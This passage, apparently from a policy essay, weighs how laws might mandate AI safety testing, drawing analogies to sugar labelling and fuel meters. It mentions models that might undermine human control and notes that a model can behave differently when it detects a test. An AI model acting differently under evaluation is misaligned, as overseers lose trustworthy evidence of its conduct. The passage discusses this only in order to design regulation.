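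Chile's legislators argued about how much sugar was too much, but sugar is easy to measure. Cotra notes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A law that fixed a standard score now could lock in a poor test and draw effort away from whatever it missed, which is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described for teachers. This is the best argument for requiring reports first and adding standard figures only where tests are good enough. Tests of hacking ability are closer to that point than tests of loyalty to human control, because testers can see whether an attack worked.

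A cereal contains the same amount of sugar whether or not it is being tested, but an AI model can behave differently when it detects a test. Hidden questions and independent testers are therefore not enough, and a law would also need to require evidence from ordinary use. That evidence is mostly people's private conversations and companies' confidential work. Fuel meters in European cars raised a milder version of this privacy problem, because collecting their readings requires the owners' consent.
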